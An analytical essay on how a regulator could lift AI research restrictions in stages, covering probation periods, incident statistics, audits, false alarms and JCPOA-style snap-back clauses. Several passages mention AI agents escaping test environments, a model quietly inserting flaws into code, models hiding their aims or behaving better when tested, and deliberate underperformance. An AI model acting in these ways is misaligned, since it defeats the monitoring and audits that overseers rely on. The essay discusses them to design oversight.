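Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission in the UK*, examined an earlier English scheme, which put local areas into three tiers from mid-October 2020 until a national lockdown on 5 November. They combined case, death and antibody survey data from 310 local authorities to estimate the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below one. They then used a statistical model to separate the effect of the tiers from changes across the country.

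The lowest tier had a negligible effect. The middle tier reduced transmission by 6% (95% interval 5% to 7%), and the strictest by 23% (21% to 25%). By the time of the lockdown, only 90 of the 310 areas had begun to suppress their epidemics. The researchers estimated that 288 would have done so if every area had been in the strictest tier.

These estimates are probably less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. The government imposed the strictest tier on places where infections were high, and people there may have become more careful anyway. Schools also closed for a week's holiday in late October, people travelled between areas in different tiers, and the scheme lasted only about three weeks. The average reproduction number fell from 1.3 to 1.1 in the first two weeks, but the researchers did not attribute the whole fall to the tiers. Evaluating each step in lifting AI restrictions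 would be harder still, because there would be perhaps five developers to compare instead of 310 local authorities.

Simulations can test many more designs. In Imperial College's *Report 9* (March 2020), Ferguson and colleagues simulated restrictions in Great Britain that switched on and off automatically. In one example, social distancing and school closures began when hospitals recorded 100 new intensive care cases in a week, and ended when the number fell below 50. The restrictions were in force about two-thirds of the time and kept demand for intensive care under control in the simulation. However, the researchers had to make assumptions about how much each measure would reduce contact, and they assumed that the public would comply each time.

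Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*, worked on a scheme that Austin, Texas, had used since May 2020. They searched for triggers, based on daily hospital admissions, that would be very likely to keep intensive care within capacity while minimising time under strict measures. In simulations, alternatives such as France's intensive care thresholds kept strict measures in place for longer than necessary or imposed them too late. Patients usually enter hospital before they need intensive care, so admissions give an earlier warning and the city can wait longer before acting.

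Both simulations depend on a fairly good understanding of how the disease spreads and how quickly it responds to restrictions. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI misbehaviour responds to a change in the share of compute used for research.

### What the period has to cover

As England's five weeks illustrate, a probation period should cover the delay before harm appears, the time needed to detect it, and the time needed to act on it. If the period leaves out any of these, a developer may move up a step before evidence against the last step has arrived.

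For AI, the delay before harm appears varies widely. An agent may escape from a test environment within days of a change. OpenAI's September incident came 23 days after its large training run restarted. If a model quietly inserts flaws into a developer's code, months may pass before one of them causes trouble. A model that hides its aims until it has more freedom has no fixed delay, so a longer probation period wouldn't help much. A regulator should therefore write down which harms a period is meant to reveal, and look for other evidence about the rest.

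A harm may take longer to detect than to occur. METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment came out 113 days after the date of the models it covered. That was a detailed review of a written report, and an auditor watching for escapes could report one much sooner. But if a release condition depends on a review like METR's, the time the review takes will largely determine how long the probation period lasts.

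Action can be quick when the rules already provide for it, but a developer may need several days to find every copy of a faulty tool or move its staff back to an older model.

### How long it takes to rule out a rare incident

Serious incidents are the hardest to test for, because a few months without one may be only weak evidence that they are rare. Suppose they happen independently at a steady rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e<sup>−rT</sup>, which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. So after T years without an incident, the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/T per year. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

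A regulator that wants to rule out a rate of more than one serious incident a year needs three years without any. Ninety days without a serious incident would still be compatible with a rate of 12 a year.

One way around this is to count near misses, such as an agent's attempt to leave its test environment that monitoring catches in time. Suppose near misses are 30 times as common as serious incidents. One serious incident a year then corresponds to 30 near misses a year, and ruling out that rate takes 3/30 of a year, or about five weeks, without a near miss.

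Five weeks without a near miss is a demanding standard. Even a developer averaging ten near misses a year, a third of the maximum rate, would have a 63% chance of recording at least one in that time. The regulator could extend the period instead of failing the developer. Under the same formula, the total would be about eight weeks with one near miss and 11 with two. But each extension gives an unsafe developer another chance to pass. If its true rate is exactly at the limit, allowing one extension raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 8%.

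The shortcut assumes a fixed ratio of near misses to serious incidents. If the true ratio were ten to one, five weeks without a near miss would be consistent with up to three serious incidents a year instead of one. The ratio could also change when a developer moves up a step, or when monitoring improves and catches more attempts. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed a similar ratio for factories in 1931, with 29 minor injuries and 300 harmless accidents for every serious injury. But serious accidents can have different causes from minor ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The Baker panel, which investigated the company's safety practices, found that BP had wrongly taken its falling personal injury rates as a sign that its industrial processes were safe.

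For AI, this means choosing near misses that could have become the serious incident in question. An agent getting through one of two barriers to the internet is probably evidence about the risk of an escape. A model cheating on a coding exercise is weaker evidence about that risk, however often it happens.

The calculation also treats every month as equally informative, but a month at the 5% step involves much less capability research than a month at the 30% step. If incidents occur in proportion to the amount of research, five clean weeks at the 30% step provide as much evidence as 30 clean weeks at the 5% step. A developer that has passed its test at 5% hasn't shown that its incident rate will be acceptable at 15%, where it would have three times as many incidents with the same safeguards. To show this without leaving the 5% step, it would need 15 clean weeks.

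A regulator could shorten a probation period by requiring more tests at once. A thousand monitored agents provide more opportunities for a near miss in a week than ten do. This works only if the tests resemble real research and the agents fail independently. A thousand copies of one model may share a flaw that goes undetected because the tests never trigger it.

### Models that change during the test

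Even if a regulator were willing to wait 36 months, the result would describe models that nobody was using any more. One common measure of a model's capability is the length of task it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and 512-fold in 36. If a model could handle a one-hour task at the start of the test, its successors could handle a 512-hour task, or about three months of full-time work, by the end.

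The table below compares several periods under this assumption. The last two columns show the highest rate of serious incidents still plausible after a clean period.

| Clean period | Growth in task length | Rate if only serious incidents count | Rate if near misses count and are 30 times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1-fold | 78 a year | 2.6 a year |
| 5 weeks | 1.2-fold | 31 a year | 1 a year |
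| 60 days | 1.4-fold | 18 a year | 0.6 a year |
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 12 a year | 0.4 a year |
| 36 months | 512-fold | 1 a year | 0.03 a year |

The figures for 36 months are the least meaningful, because they give the first month as much weight as the last. If an arbitrary discount instead halved the weight of a clean month each time the length of task doubled, even an endless clean record would be worth only 5.8 months of current evidence. The regulator could then never rule out a rate of six serious incidents a year. The discount affects the test based on near misses much less, since the clean period it needs grows only from about five weeks to six.

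In March 2021, California began revising the thresholds for its COVID-19 tiers because vaccination had made a given number of cases less dangerous, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2021). An AI regulator may need to do the opposite and tighten the limit on near misses from one step to the next, because a given number of near misses could become more dangerous as models improve. For example, an agent that gets past a barrier can do more damage if it is better at hacking.

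The restriction itself should slow the growth. If it stretched the doubling time from four months to eight, task length would grow 1.3-fold in three months and about 23-fold in 36. That would make a 90-day test more informative, but with the discount above, the doubling time would have to exceed two years before any clean record could rule out one serious incident a year. The restriction might also have less effect than expected, since the developer may be able to buy access to a better model from an unrestricted rival.

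### Anthropic's 14-day wait and six-week delay

One of the two delays Anthropic announced for itself on 30 November 2026 is the 14-day minimum age for models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that it applies to each model that advances the frontier. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said even a limited delay would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the company may lengthen it.

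Fourteen days is short for a probation period. Even if near misses are 30 times as common as serious incidents, two clean weeks are still consistent with 2.6 serious incidents a year. OpenAI's September incident would have come nine days after a 14-day probation ended. And since the new model isn't yet doing capability research, the wait can't directly show how it will behave when it starts. Two weeks could still be enough to run a set of tests prepared in advance, but the 14-day rule, like the AI Futures Project's nine-month one, doesn't require the model to pass them.

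The wait makes more sense as a limit on how quickly one generation can help build the next. If each generation had to wait 14 days before work on its successor began, there could be at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would reduce the maximum to between four and six. In practice, training takes time and several models are in development at once, so the effect is harder to calculate.

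Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay automation. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid acceleration, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and those for the longer wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

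The other delay postpones Anthropic's next pretraining run by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no safety or security incident caused it. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. There was plenty to fix, but the count would be more informative if Anthropic had said how many of the issues were serious.

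Lifland estimates that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, although he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. A regulator who delays one run for six weeks would therefore slow capabilities much less than one who halts capability research for the same time. Such a delay also differs from a probation period, because the developer spends it preparing for a step instead of showing how it behaves after taking one.

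Preparation is still worthwhile. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI companies should slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The January date, like those in England's roadmap, is the earliest possible one. But England published its four tests, and Anthropic has not published a standard for the safety progress it requires. Its recent pause on the general release of new frontier models has no set end date. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect harmful requests.

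The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because the company had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could presumably check both dates from internal records. A regulator that relies on minimum periods would need at least the same ability, since a developer that chooses the start date can make a delay look longer than it was.

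A more basic disagreement concerns how much time safety work needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks that good choices can make the risks very small, and calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China, because researchers are not close to knowing how to align superintelligent systems with high confidence. If he is right, a developer could pass every probation period and still not be ready for the last step. A probation period tests the safeguards a developer already has, so changing its length won't supply a missing method for aligning much more capable models.

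### A period for the example ladder

Under the rule and the arithmetic, each step of the example ladder would last roughly nine weeks. The near-miss test takes about six weeks once older evidence counts for less, which also covers the 23 days before OpenAI's September incident. I assume auditors need two more weeks to review the records and the developer needs one to act on what they find, but both allowances are guesses. The total of 63 days is close to the bottom of Amodei's range, though he proposed his figure for a different purpose.

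Three such periods, at 5%, 15% and 30%, would take 27 weeks. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 2.9-fold from the start of the 5% step to the removal of the limit. If each review took 113 days, as METR's did, the three periods would take 16 months and task length would grow 16-fold. Speeding up audits would therefore do more to keep the evidence current than shortening the observation period, and the easiest way to do that is probably to give auditors access from the first day of each step.

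These figures make sense only if the developer uses roughly the same models throughout a probation period. METR's list of Anthropic's unreleased models suggests that a new one can arrive every month or two. If every new model restarted the period, a developer that used each one in its research might never complete nine weeks. But if new models never restarted it, the developer could pass probation based on the record of a model it had already replaced.

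A minimum age for models doesn't solve this, because it delays each model by the same amount and new ones still enter the research at the same intervals. The regulator needs a separate rule that either bars the developer from bringing a significantly more capable model into its research until the current period ends, or restarts the period if the developer brings one in.

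## Choosing the evidence that permits the next step or reverses the last one

A probation period gives a regulator time to gather evidence, but the regulator still has to decide how much is enough. It should lift the next restriction only if it has positive evidence that doing so is safe. A lack of alarming results isn't sufficient, because a developer that ran few tests would have none to report. The regulator should be able to restore a restriction on partial evidence, since a full investigation can take months and the developer would continue the dangerous research in the meantime.

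The same attitude to risk can justify requiring strong evidence to move a developer up a step but only weak evidence to move it down. Suppose that staying on a dangerous step would do 19 times as much harm as leaving a safe one unnecessarily. The two expected harms are equal when the chance of danger is 5% (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). The regulator should therefore move a developer down whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, and let it move up only when it is more than 95% confident that the next step is safe. The figure of 19 is invented, and nobody can estimate these chances precisely for AI, but any ratio well above one gives the same pattern. The chance of danger accepted for a move up should also be somewhat lower than the chance that triggers a move down, so that a developer near the threshold doesn't keep moving up and down.

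### Release conditions in proposed international agreements

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt that would last until researchers have "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. An official applying this demanding standard would still have to decide what to measure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for more specific conditions, assuming that NATO members and China have capped training compute and intend to raise the cap gradually.

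Finke examined eight agreements, counting the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol as one. The others deal with nuclear weapons, missile defence, biological weapons, warships and greenhouse gases. None of the eight has specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover a single country leaving early. For example, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either side to withdraw over "extraordinary events" that threatened its supreme interests, and the United States left in 2002.

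Finke then rated possible conditions on four tests, listed here from most to least weight. The first is accuracy, which means the condition tracks whether the risk has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it without reducing the risk. The second is whether countries keep enough sovereignty to leave if they change their minds. The third is verifiability, which means it is clear when the parties have met the condition. The fourth is whether the condition has a successful precedent.

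| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition in the agreement | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
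| Withdrawal by one country after exceptional events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one author's judgments. The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems too high, because Finke also calls such an absence weak evidence and doubts that a good record under restrictions shows that development would be safe without them.

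Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate. But it is hard to turn into a definite test. In one of Finke's examples, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. Once anyone could take part, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A regulator that had accepted the first result as a release condition would have relied on a safeguard that outsiders could defeat.

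Finke recommends leaving the release conditions until later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

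Even if the cap lengthened the doubling time for task length to eight months, models could handle tasks about 180 times as long by the end of the five years. Extending the restriction would also need the countries' agreement, so a deadlock would seem to end it, whereas a snap-back would keep it in place during a deadlock.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed ban on large training runs:

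- Alignment researchers have a record, lasting years, of solving the problems they work on.
- Experts agree that the available methods would work on superintelligence.
- There are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

Governments might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

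These lists are more useful for deciding when to end a long halt than for raising a limit in stages. Neither has separate requirements for what a developer must show to move from 5% to 15% and what it must show before the limit is removed. They also lack numerical levels, an observation period after each increase, and a trigger for lowering the limit again.

### Recombinant DNA research, 1976 to 1982

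American rules on gene splicing came closer to staged relaxation. In the early 1970s scientists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and some feared that they might accidentally create bacteria that spread disease or cancer. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. It banned six types of experiment and assigned most others to one of four levels of laboratory containment, from P1, close to ordinary practice, to P4, for the most dangerous organisms. The guidelines bound laboratories with NIH funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

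Much of the research used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, so the risk depended partly on whether K-12 could survive in people and infect them with the foreign DNA it carried. British researchers had already found that K-12 usually disappeared from the gut within days after volunteers swallowed it. At NIH, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led a more direct test in a P4 laboratory. Their team inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice at very low doses, into K-12, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The team reported in 1979 that live bacteria carrying the viral DNA on plasmids, small loops of DNA, did not infect the mice. Some other forms of the spliced DNA did cause infections when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself.

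NIH eased its rules on recombinant DNA research in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 lowered the containment required for many experiments and exempted others. In 1980 NIH moved most work with the K-12 strain of E. coli to the lowest containment level, and in 1981 it exempted most of that work. In 1982 it dropped the outright bans, though some experiments still needed its approval. NIH does not appear to have reversed any major easing in those years.

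The experiments were only part of the reason. Scientists had also worked for several years without a known accident, and both they and the growing biotechnology industry wanted looser rules. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in 1979 that the recent experiments had not assessed all the risks.

Still, Rowe and Martin's approach is a good model for a release condition. They chose a specific danger, used an animal in which a failure would be easy to see, and ran the test under strict containment before NIH relaxed the rules for similar work. An AI regulator could require a similar test that gives models opportunities to escape from a sealed environment into a simulated internet. The comparison is limited because K-12 changed little between 1976 and 1982 and could not detect a test and behave better during it, as an AI model might. NIH also never had to restore the old rules,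 so we can't learn from its experience how well a reversal would have worked.

### Incidents and near misses

Developers hold most of the records of what goes wrong during AI research. Public counts largely cover misuse of AI instead, which is weak evidence about the safety of capability research. Finke cites the AI Risk Repository, which recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them, more than half, to malicious actors.

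OpenAI's own review is closer to what a regulator would need. The Straits Times reported that, by late October 2026, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The figure counts organisations rather than incidents and does not show how many cases were serious. It came from a broad search of the models' activity, and a developer that had not searched would have had less to report.

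A developer could lower its incident count by classifying near misses as software faults, recording several as one, or monitoring fewer agents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose. Auditors could check a developer's count by secretly staging harmless escape attempts. If the monitoring caught 8 of 20 staged attempts and the developer reported 4 real ones, the true number was probably nearer 10, assuming that real attempts are about as easy to detect.

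A confirmed serious incident is a good snap-back trigger because a single one is enough to justify restoring the previous restrictions. Near misses can count towards decisions to restore restrictions or to lift more of them, provided the regulator knows how much of the activity the developer is monitoring.

### Capability scores

Artificial Analysis, which evaluates AI models, publishes an overall score similar to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place with a score of 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

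Public rankings leave out unreleased models, which matter most for a restriction on research. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document accompanying that model, Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that its figure may exaggerate the real improvement.

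Besides training a model to underperform, a developer could distort the score by delaying a test or submitting a weaker version. Auditors can prevent this by choosing which models to test and when.

Even an accurate score measures only what a model can do, not whether the safeguards around it work. Its best use is probably to decide when a new model is capable enough that the probation period should restart, for example because it scores more than a set amount above the model already tested.

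### The share of AI research done by AI

In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a different measure. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

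A regulator couldn't use these figures to compare the two companies. A developer could also lower its share without changing the research, by having an employee approve each plan so that a person was nominally leading. The effect on the speed of research matters more. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

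The speed-up from AI is hard to use as a trigger when the estimate is close to the threshold. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. If a trigger had been set at two, the choice between these descriptions could have determined whether the restriction returned.

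Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

A regulator could act on partial information by applying the trigger to the upper end of the estimated range. METR's 95% interval for the acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8, so a trigger of 2 would bring the restriction back. This would also give the developer a reason to share better data, since a more precise estimate might bring the upper end below 2.

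### Compute use

Compute is the easiest indicator to measure, because a developer's records show which jobs ran on which chips. But a regulator can misread it by looking at only part of the total. OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model on 7 August, and in the following week the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total compute for the RL work in question fell by only about 2%. A regulator that monitored Astra alone would have greatly overestimated how much the restriction was reducing research.

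Total compute doesn't show the purpose of the work either. OpenAI says most of the compute Astra used between 20 July and 6 August was for testing safety and security improvements. Somebody would have to check that claim, because a developer could relabel capability research as safety work or have another company do that research.

On the example ladder, exceeding the compute limit is a suitable snap-back trigger because it is a clear breach. Staying within the limit is only evidence of compliance, so it shouldn't count as a reason to raise the limit.

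### Audit findings

Auditors can look for weaknesses before they cause an incident. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried this at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had people accompany them on site and provided devices that never left the premises.

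METR and Redwood found several weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October, 72 days after the review. By then, OpenAI had restarted frontier training, on 1 October. The findings were also partly out of date, because OpenAI had been expanding its monitoring system during the review and the findings described the system as it was on or before 21 July.

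A weakness should count as fixed for a release condition only after the auditors have tested the repair, because even an honest developer's repair can miss part of the problem or create another one. The regulator shouldn't wait for that test before acting on a trigger. A serious weakness in a safeguard that the current step depends on should be enough to stop the affected work until the auditors are satisfied.

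A developer can influence an audit by limiting its scope, its length or what the auditors may publish. In the pilot, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent. METR had better terms in its study of Anthropic's research speed. It could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

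According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the full details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a regulator that can keep secrets should get the full report when deciding whether to allow the next step.

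### False alarms

An indicator that is usually right can still give frequent false alarms if a regulator checks it often enough. Suppose the regulator checks it every month, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe developer. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 46%. With five such indicators, any of which could reverse the last step, the chance would be about 95% if the errors are independent. If each false alarm sent the developer back a stage for another nine-week probation period, the developer might never reach the final stage.

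Requiring two bad readings in a row would reduce the chance of a false trigger in a year to about 2.6% for one indicator and 12% for five. It would also delay the trigger by at least a month when the danger is real, and often longer, because a reading can miss a real problem. If each reading had an 80% chance of detecting the problem, the first bad reading would come after 1.25 months on average, but two in a row would take 2.8 months. California's COVID-19 scheme had a similar rule, which the state cut from two weeks of bad figures to one when cases rose quickly.

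Errors may not be independent, since a faulty test may give the same wrong result next month and an incident that auditors misclassified may stay in the figures. If one false reading made the next one false half the time, the chance of two in a row during the year would be about 14% instead of 2.6%. The second reading should therefore use a different method or different auditors where possible.

The regulator could also respond in two stages. After one bad reading, the developer would stay on its current step but start no new large training runs, and after a second it would move down. This limits what the developer can do during the extra month without making it give up a step because of one measurement error. A confirmed serious incident should need no second reading, since the rule is meant to handle noisy measurements.

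### When reporting brings the restriction back

If disclosing an incident can bring back a restriction, developers have a reason not to look for incidents. A limit on near misses strengthens this incentive, because a company that monitors every agent will probably find more near misses than one that monitors a tenth of its agents, even if the first company's research is safer. OpenAI's search of its models' activity would have brought the company closer to renewed restrictions if every case it found had counted towards a trigger.

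Penalties for concealment help only if the chance of discovery is high enough. Suppose moving down a step would cost a developer $1 billion, and a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming to light. If it did, the developer would have to move down anyway and also pay a fine. Concealment would be cheaper on average unless the fine was more than $4 billion. If auditors raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough. But a developer can't conceal something it never detected, so these penalties alone might encourage it to monitor less.

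Protecting people who report safety problems gives them less reason to hide them. American pilots can report problems to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't fine them or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could similarly waive fines for near misses that a developer reports promptly, and stop employers from punishing staff who report them. It would still need to count those near misses when judging whether the step is safe. As a compromise, a promptly reported near miss could halt only the type of work involved, unless the total exceeds the limit, but hiding one would move the developer down a step immediately.

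Embedded auditors are probably the most useful of these remedies, because they can read the original records, stage escape attempts and test repairs. They would also make a minimum level of monitoring enforceable, so a developer couldn't improve its record by monitoring less. However, auditors may come to depend on the company for future access, and The Straits Times notes developers' concern that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Two accompanied visitors who stay for three weeks can't do this job throughout a probation period. The regulator would need to set the terms of access itself and make access a condition of every step, including the lowest, so that a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by ending the audit.

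## Writing a clause that brings restrictions back automatically

A trigger is only useful if the restriction returns when the trigger is met. Developers will argue against reinstating it, and officials may have their own reasons to hesitate, so a snap-back clause is a way to make that decision in advance.

The best-documented example comes from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the nuclear deal that Iran made in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the deal, provided for ending six earlier resolutions against Iran, and set out how they could be brought back.

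### From a complaint to renewed sanctions

A country that thought another had broken the deal began by taking the matter to the Joint Commission, on which all the parties sat. The commission had 15 days to settle it. The dispute could then go to the foreign ministers for another 15 days. A three-person board could also give a non-binding opinion, either during the ministers' review or instead of it, and the commission had up to five days to consider that opinion. The commission and the ministers could take longer only if everyone agreed.

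After these 35 days, a country that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", which the deal did not define. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted such a resolution, the old sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining country could stop the process by telling the Council that Iran had fixed the problem. Without extensions, the whole sequence took up to 65 days.

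The wording of the vote reversed the usual effect of a veto. A Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can block it. Normally, a country with one ally among the five is safe from UN sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, the Council voted on continuing sanctions relief, so a veto would end it. A permanent member that belonged to the deal could notify the Council, veto the resolution and restore the sanctions by itself, and no other member could veto their return.

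Under the resolution, the sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned, provided the work was consistent with the deal and with both the new and the old resolutions. This meant a company could hardly rely on the exemption if it had agreed to do something the old resolutions banned. The Council also decided not to penalise companies later for business that had been lawful when they did it.

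The resolution was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. If the sanctions returned before then, the end date would no longer apply and they would continue. A country that wanted them back therefore had to notify the Council by about 17 September, or start in mid-August if it meant to go through the full dispute procedure first.

### The American attempt in 2020

France, Germany and the UK first used the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the parties extended the discussions on 23 January and then indefinitely on 4 February. The 15-day limit did not force a decision because the parties could agree to extend it.

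The United States, which had left the deal in 2018, notified the Security Council directly on 20 August 2020. It claimed that it could still do so because Resolution 2231 names it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, arguing that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's presidents in August and September declined to act on the notification, and the Council never held the vote.

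On 19 September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned anyway. Hardly any other country applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. A valid notification would bring the sanctions back automatically, but nobody had the job of deciding whether a notification was valid, so in practice the other Council members decided by ignoring the American one.

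### The European notification in 2025

By 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The deal's limit was 3.67%. France, Germany and the UK notified the Council on 28 August, and offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed the stockpile. On 9 September Iran agreed with the IAEA in Cairo to restart cooperation, but the Europeans thought the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

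South Korea, which held the Council presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Mishra reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained. Russia and China then proposed extending the arrangement by six months, to 18 April 2026. The Council rejected this on 26 September by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

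Neither resolution came near nine votes, so both would have failed even without the votes of France, the UK and the US. Reversing the vote still mattered, because if the nine opponents had needed to pass a resolution imposing the same sanctions, Russia and China would almost certainly have vetoed it.

The restored resolutions banned uranium enrichment, restricted Iran's work on ballistic missiles, renewed an arms embargo and froze the assets of dozens of people and organisations, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains. These measures all returned at once because the clause had no option to restore only some of them.

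### The legal objections

Iran, Russia and China say that the sanctions never returned. Sedehi examines their arguments in *UN Sanctions on Iran*. The most technical is that the Europeans started the deal's dispute procedure in 2020 but never went through its later steps. Under this argument, a notification without those steps is invalid because the deal is an annex to the resolution. The British ambassador replied that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance.

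The resolution's paragraph on notifications supports the British reading. But the objection has some merit, because the complaining country is also expected under the deal to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had raised the same objection against Iran when Iran cited the American withdrawal as its reason for reducing compliance.

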